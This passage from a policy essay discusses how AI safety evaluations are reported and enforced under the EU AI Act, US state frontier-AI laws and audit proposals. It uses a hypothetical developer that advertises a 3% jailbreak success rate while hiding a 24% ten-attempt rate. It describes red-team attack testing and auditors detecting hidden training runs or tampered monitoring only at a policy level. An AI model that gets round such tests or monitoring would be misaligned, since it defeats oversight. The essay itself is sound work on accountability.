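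The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received the safety questions.

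In November, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these rules yet.

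Uuk also describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should learn to verify those declarations, including evaluation results. This seems right, because a regulator that only reads Model Reports will have trouble spotting a test the company left out.

### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model (roughly, one trained with an enormous amount of computing power), they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

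"Catastrophic" here covers only certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that often gave dangerous advice about self-harm could seriously harm individual users without triggering any of these duties.

New York and Illinois have used the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois went further by requiring an annual independent audit. This requirement applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

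| Law | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California's SB 813 | 1 January 2027 | None for developers that don't take part |

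The Illinois audit is probably best described as an audit of the developer's compliance, though lawyers disagree. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, and Latham & Watkins describe it this way, while DLA Piper (2026) refers to audits of AI models. A compliance auditor compares the developer's records with its promises and may never run the model. The auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework even if the tests were poor.

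California's governor signed two more laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme in which independent verification organisations assess AI systems and models, according to the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. It doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. AB 1405 presumably takes effect on 1 January 2027, the default for California laws signed this year, though the registry may open later.

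### The White House accord

The federal government has no comparable law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so the government can't fine a company for ignoring it. In October, Gizmodo reported that Trump had named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

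Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. This may make a federal law more likely, but Trump could veto one.

### What do the texts leave open?

None of these texts specifies which metric a developer should use. The Code is the most detailed, but it mentions statistical significance only as one way a company might demonstrate internal validity, so a Model Report without confidence intervals could still comply. For human graders, it suggests hiding where the answers came from or reporting how often the graders agree. It doesn't limit how often an automated grader can be wrong or call for a count of the grader's misses and false alarms.

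The Code requires a separate analysis of each systemic risk, so a company can't average its results on weapons with those on manipulation. But chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers count as one risk, so a company could pool its results on all four and hide a high failure rate on chemical weapons. The Code also doesn't fix the number of attempts per prompt or require companies to reveal how many variants of a model they tested.

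The state laws leave even more to developers, who choose the tests and then promise to follow their own plans. Lawmakers had some reason to avoid naming particular tests. A law that named SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI released it would have required companies to keep reporting scores on it after OpenAI found it unreliable.

### How could technical standards help?

A technical standard could supply the missing details, and experts could revise it more easily than legislators could amend a law. For attack tests, it might require the success rate for each hazard after one attempt and after ten, a 95% interval for each rate, and a table of the grader's mistakes on several hundred human-labelled responses. Regulators could check a report against that list without deciding which statistics are adequate.

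Such a standard could gain legal weight without new legislation. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. A European standards body writes harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Signatories of the Code may be able to rely on international standards too. In California, SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards.

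A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards for the AI Act, but the Commission's main request concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications. The work has run late, and in October 2025 the two bodies announced measures to speed it up, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 55 does not appear to have a harmonised standard yet, so companies still have no official version of its "standardised protocols".

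ISO and IEC, the international bodies behind the 2022 specification on classification, have been working on ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. Its planned parts include ones on red-teaming and on systems that respond to text prompts. These could eventually cover much of what a safety benchmark does, but neither body seems to have published a standard format for reporting safety results. NIST's voluntary draft guidance addresses some of the same topics.

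### Hearth's 3% under the EU and Illinois rules

Suppose Hearth releases HearthChat 3.1 without publishing its full report, and advertises that "attacks on HearthChat succeed just 3% of the time". In its records, 24% of the weapons requests succeeded within ten attempts. Assume that Hearth trained the model itself, that it is large enough for both laws to apply, that it has signed the Code, and that the weapons are chemical and biological.

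In the EU, the advertisement alone probably wouldn't breach the AI Act, because neither Article 55 nor the Code regulates advertising. But the Code requires Hearth's Model Report to contain all relevant results and compare them across test settings, so Hearth would fail to follow the Code if it sent only the 3% figure. Because the Code is voluntary, the Commission could fine Hearth only for breaching the Act itself, perhaps on the grounds that Hearth hadn't properly documented its attacks on the model.

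The AI Office might not notice that Hearth left out the ten-attempt test. None of the samples would come from that test, and five random samples from the one-attempt test, in which 12 of 400 attacks worked, would have only a 14% chance of including a successful attack.

The clearest breach would be if the AI Office formally asked how HearthChat performs under repeated attacks and Hearth replied with the 3% figure. Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is a separate ground for a fine under Article 101, so Hearth could be fined even though the figure was accurate. The Commission would need to show that Hearth acted intentionally or negligently, which shouldn't be hard when the company's own records contain the 24% figure.

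Hearth couldn't breach Illinois's SB 315 before 2027. The law probably has the same ban on misleading statements as California's, since it follows the same template. From 2027, whether Hearth breached it would depend largely on whether the 3% figure counts as a statement about catastrophic risk. Hearth could argue that its advertisement was about attacks in general, including burglary and stalking. It couldn't argue that if it used the figure in its transparency report to summarise the risk from weapons, and it could hardly claim good faith.

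From 2028, an auditor would also compare Hearth's conduct with its framework. If Hearth had promised to postpone any release when more than 5% of weapons requests succeeded within ten attempts, the auditor should find a violation. If it had promised only to "test against common jailbreaks", the auditor might find that it had complied. This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

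Hearth could also avoid an embarrassing result by never running the ten-attempt test. That could breach the Code, which requires Hearth's testers to match what criminals can do, because a criminal can easily try ten times. In Illinois, skipping the test would probably be legal unless Hearth's framework promised such a test.

Consumer law may be a better way to stop the advertisement itself. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims about any product, whatever the size of the company or the risk. In 2025, it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said independent tests had found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

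## How could a shared reporting standard be enforced?

Suppose Hearth advertises its 3% figure and doesn't mention the 24%. To enforce a reporting standard, someone has to discover the missing result and penalise Hearth for leaving it out. The organisations that might do this differ in what information they can see and what benefits they can withhold from Hearth.

| Possible enforcer | What it can see | What it can withhold |
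|---|---|---|
| Benchmark owner | Results it measures or that developers submit | The benchmark's name and a place in its results |
| Journal or conference | The paper, and any files it asks for | Publication |
| Buyer or insurer | Whatever the developer agrees to show before signing | A contract or insurance cover |
| Third-party evaluator | Whatever the developer gives it access to | A favourable statement |
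| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Access to the market, in the EU |

Benchmark owners can act quickly, as MLCommons can against a company that misuses the MLPerf name. But Hearth wrote its own 400 requests, so no outside benchmark owner can control how it reports the results. Journals can't enforce a standard on a model report that a developer publishes on its own website.

A hospital can refuse to buy HearthChat until it sees a full report, but a parent can't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules and make leading AI companies carry explicit insurance for AI risks. An insurer that had to pay for HearthChat's mistakes would have a reason to check the 3% figure itself, but less reason to worry about a catastrophe that cost far more than the policy's limit.

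Third-party evaluators may see the most detail, but they have little power to make a company act on what they find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published since March 2023. Of these findings, 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard, that it credited to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

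These figures probably overstate how often companies ignored the findings, because a company that fixed a flaw without announcing it is counted as not having responded. Outsiders can't tell whether a company made such a fix, so enforcement will probably need both an evaluator who can see the company's records and a buyer or regulator who can act on the evaluator's findings.

### What could an auditor detect?

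Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using non-public information. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit of one product can be accurate and still mislead. A developer might have a well-protected public chatbot and a riskier version that only its staff or partners use. It might also loosen a filter after the audit.

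The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Typical length | Cost | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several model versions, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, decision records and staff interviews |
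| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data, detailed logs and safety-related messages |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections |

Brundage and colleagues describe what each level can detect in general terms. Applied to Hearth's benchmark claims, their descriptions imply roughly the following.

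An AAL-1 auditor would run its own attacks on HearthChat and would probably discover that repeated attempts often succeed, which would show that 3% was a poor guide to the danger. But it wouldn't know that Hearth had already measured 24%, because auditors at this level mostly take the company's word for what it did.

At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun a sample of Hearth's tests and read some of the logs, so it could find the missing ten-attempt test. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect cherry-picked results. The auditor would also check that the tested model is the one customers use. The auditor could still miss a test that doesn't appear in the records it sampled.

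An AAL-3 auditor could search all the training data for test prompts and count how many variants Hearth tried before choosing one to report. The auditor should also catch most attempts at concealment, including major undisclosed training runs, but would have to assume that the monitoring systems worked as intended. An AAL-4 audit is meant to catch even fairly small hidden training runs and tampering with the monitoring systems.

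Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. AAL-1 seems too weak to enforce a reporting standard, which mainly has to prevent selective reporting. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do. Hearth would then gain less by withholding its logs.

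Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for audits. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, describes a more modest role for outsiders in its report on third-party assessments. It lists three functions:

- **Confirmation**, in which outsiders rerun the developer's tests, or review its methods or its reasoning.
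- **Robustness**, in which they test the model with methods of their own.
- **Supplementation**, in which they lend the developer expertise or extra staff.

A company that hired two biologists to help write test questions could truthfully say that outside experts took part, even if nobody had checked its results. A reporting standard should therefore require developers to state what the outside experts did. Outside checks also have limits. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a review of methods can't catch mistakes in running the test, and that full replication is expensive and may expose trade secrets.

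### Payment, access and the right to publish

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They would also standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. Someone other than the audited company would have to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. A fund would make evaluators less dependent on any one client, though they might still hesitate to offend the industry as a whole.

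Evaluators also depend on developers for access. According to NPR, METR says it takes no payment from AI companies except free use of their products, but acknowledges that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Developers can also limit what evaluators find by giving them too little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model, but SecureBio got four.

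SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluation organisations. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist on access and conflicts of interest. It says evaluators often need at least 20 business days. The checklist didn't get SecureBio more time, but it let readers see how rushed the test was.

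The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. They should have the same access as highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, the right to publish after a time-limited redaction process, and no other significant business with the company. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, may not meet the last condition, because it also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, according to NPR.

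OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded evaluators on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that access matters because evaluators who see only the final version of a model can't detect dangerous behaviour that arises earlier, while the company is using the model internally.

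The AI Evaluator Forum's rules have gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes a question in AEF-1 about whether staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or is negotiating a job there, can answer no. Bak-Coleman says this happened in an assessment of Anthropic, when one evaluator was in talks about a job there. He cites METR's own disclosure page, so METR seems to have volunteered the information.

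Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 stops the tested company from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly stop a competitor from doing so. His examples show that the rules miss some conflicts, but they don't show that any evaluator changed a result. A ban on everyone with past ties would exclude many of the few people with the necessary skills. It would be more practical to ask about ties from the past few years, as the journal PNAS does for the past 48 months, and to keep people with recent ties out of the final judgment.

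### One possible design

Suppose a shared standard had covered HearthChat 3.1 from the start. It could have seven parts, each aimed at a particular misuse.

**A required core** of details would be the same for every safety evaluation. Hearth would have to state the exact system, the number of requests and attempts, the grader's error rates, the uncertainty, the result for each hazard, the number of variants tested, and who ran and paid for the test. It could no longer publish the 3% without saying that attackers had only one attempt. Hearth should already have most of these details, so the main expense would be paying people to check the grader.

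**Annexes** would add requirements for particular risks. One on biological weapons might require human scores for comparison, and one on self-harm might require testing over long conversations. This would stop developers from testing a severe hazard with a method that suits a mild one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). Each annex would need its own experts and regular revision, and developers would argue about which ones applied to them.

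**Requiring a reason for each omission** would make it harder to hide a bad result by citing security. Hearth would label each gap with a reason, such as "dangerous to publish" or "trade secret", and show the missing material to an outside checker. But the checker would need secure facilities, and sometimes the reason alone could give attackers a hint.

**A registered plan** would make unreported tests easier to detect. Before testing, Hearth would file a dated list of its tests, its metrics and the result that would delay the release. The registry could keep the plan sealed until the release so that rivals couldn't learn from it. If the plan included ten attempts per request and the report covered only one, anyone could then see the difference. Testers often find reasons to change a test partway through, so Hearth should be able to amend the plan if it dates and explains the change. Hearth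 could still hide the ten-attempt test by running it before filing and leaving it out of the plan, so the registry would have to ask about earlier tests and an auditor would have to check the logs for them.

**Random checks of raw records** could catch false entries. When Hearth published its report, it would file a digital fingerprint of all its records, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits them. A checker would then pick responses at random to read. Suppose Hearth had recorded 20 unsafe responses as safe in a test of 400, which would lower the reported unsafe rate by five percentage points. A checker who read 60 responses would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. If Hearth had misrecorded only four, the chance would be 48%. Reading 60 responses might cost a couple of thousand dollars, but secure access could cost much more because the records may contain working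 jailbreaks. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, consulted 39 experts on the risks of different types of access.

**Public corrections** would stop a false claim from circulating after someone disproved it. Hearth would have to post a correction wherever it had made the claim, and the registry would keep both versions. The standard could also give Hearth 30 days to reply publicly to any serious finding from outside, which would address the silence that the Belfer Center documented. Hearth's lawyers might resist, because a correction could become evidence in a lawsuit.

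**Penalties would escalate** for companies that keep breaking the rules. Hearth might first get a public notice, then more frequent checks at its own expense, and then lose the right to say it follows the standard. After that, public buyers could exclude it, and regulators could fine it where the law allows. Every step needs an appeals process, which takes time and money. Penalizing bad results would give developers a reason to avoid difficult tests, so the penalties should apply only to concealing or misreporting results.

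Hearth could refuse to join while the scheme was voluntary. Buyers could put some pressure on Hearth by asking for a compliant report, but only a law could compel a company to join if it was willing to lose those customers.

### Is it too early for binding rules?

NIST said in an outline for a standard on AI testing that it didn't expect to prescribe specific methods, because testing methods are still changing quickly. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes consistent standards for valid and reproducible results as still at an early stage. A rule written now could force developers to keep using a bad test.

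Binding rules could also encourage box-ticking, a danger that Brundage and colleagues acknowledge in their proposal. Hearth could fill in every field with vague text. In the PLOS ONE trial, asking authors to complete a checklist for animal research did little to improve their papers.

If the rules set a target, developers will work towards it. Chowdhury and Kumar argue in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* that leaderboards already have this effect. Suppose a regulator required an attack success rate below 5% when attackers have ten attempts with public jailbreaks. Hearth could train HearthChat to resist those particular jailbreaks and leave it just as vulnerable to new ones.

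Enforcement might hurt small evaluators most. NPR quotes an estimate that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. A university group can't spend $300,000 on an audit. If only accredited auditors counted, companies would have an excuse to ignore everyone else. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

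The immaturity of methods is a much stronger objection to rules on metrics than to rules on disclosure. Experts can disagree about whether one attempt or ten is the better test and still agree that the report must state how many attempts were used. Disclosure would also help settle the disagreement. If 20 developers published the rates for both one attempt and ten, with their graders' error rates, researchers could later check which rate better predicted misuse.

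Disclosure rules also give developers less to optimise, because they don't set a score to reach. They don't prevent box-ticking, so the design needs random checks. The full rules could apply only to developers that use a result to justify a release or sell a product, which would protect small evaluators. A university group would follow the core rules where it could, and Hearth would have to reply to the group's serious findings whether or not the group was accredited.

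Rules can also carry version numbers and expiry dates. Each requirement might lapse after two years unless the standard's maintainers could show that readers had used the information it called for. Reports would cite the version they followed, so that nobody judged a 2026 report by 2028 rules. Results should expire too, and Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Under that rule, Hearth's 3% would lapse as soon as the company changed its filter.

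It therefore seems reasonable to make the core of the standard binding soon for the largest developers and to keep rules on particular metrics voluntary until there is evidence that they work.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a forum post by a writer from the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies, so that critics have to show a model is dangerous. Better disclosure can't answer this objection, though a registered plan would shift a little of the burden back, because Hearth would have to say beforehand which result would stop a release. But Hearth could choose a very lenient threshold, and a reporting standard would only require it to publish that choice. Governments would still have to decide what evidence of safety a developer needs before releasing a model.

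### Who would maintain the standard?

If a reporting standard's rules expire, someone has to renew them. NIST plans to hand its draft on AI testing to a private standards body, which could develop it into a voluntary standard. NIST doesn't expect to maintain the document after that. The AI Evaluator Forum could maintain a reporting standard, but it would be writing rules for its own members. So would the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers.

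Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want funding for independent studies of audit quality, with published results.

Such a body could also maintain the reporting standard, but its membership would need to differ from an accounting board's. It would need developers and evaluators, who know which disclosures are practical, as well as hospitals, insurers and people harmed by chatbots, who know which disclosures they need. No single group should have a majority. The body would also need a steady income, perhaps from a compulsory levy on large developers, because developers could withdraw voluntary contributions after a ruling they disliked.
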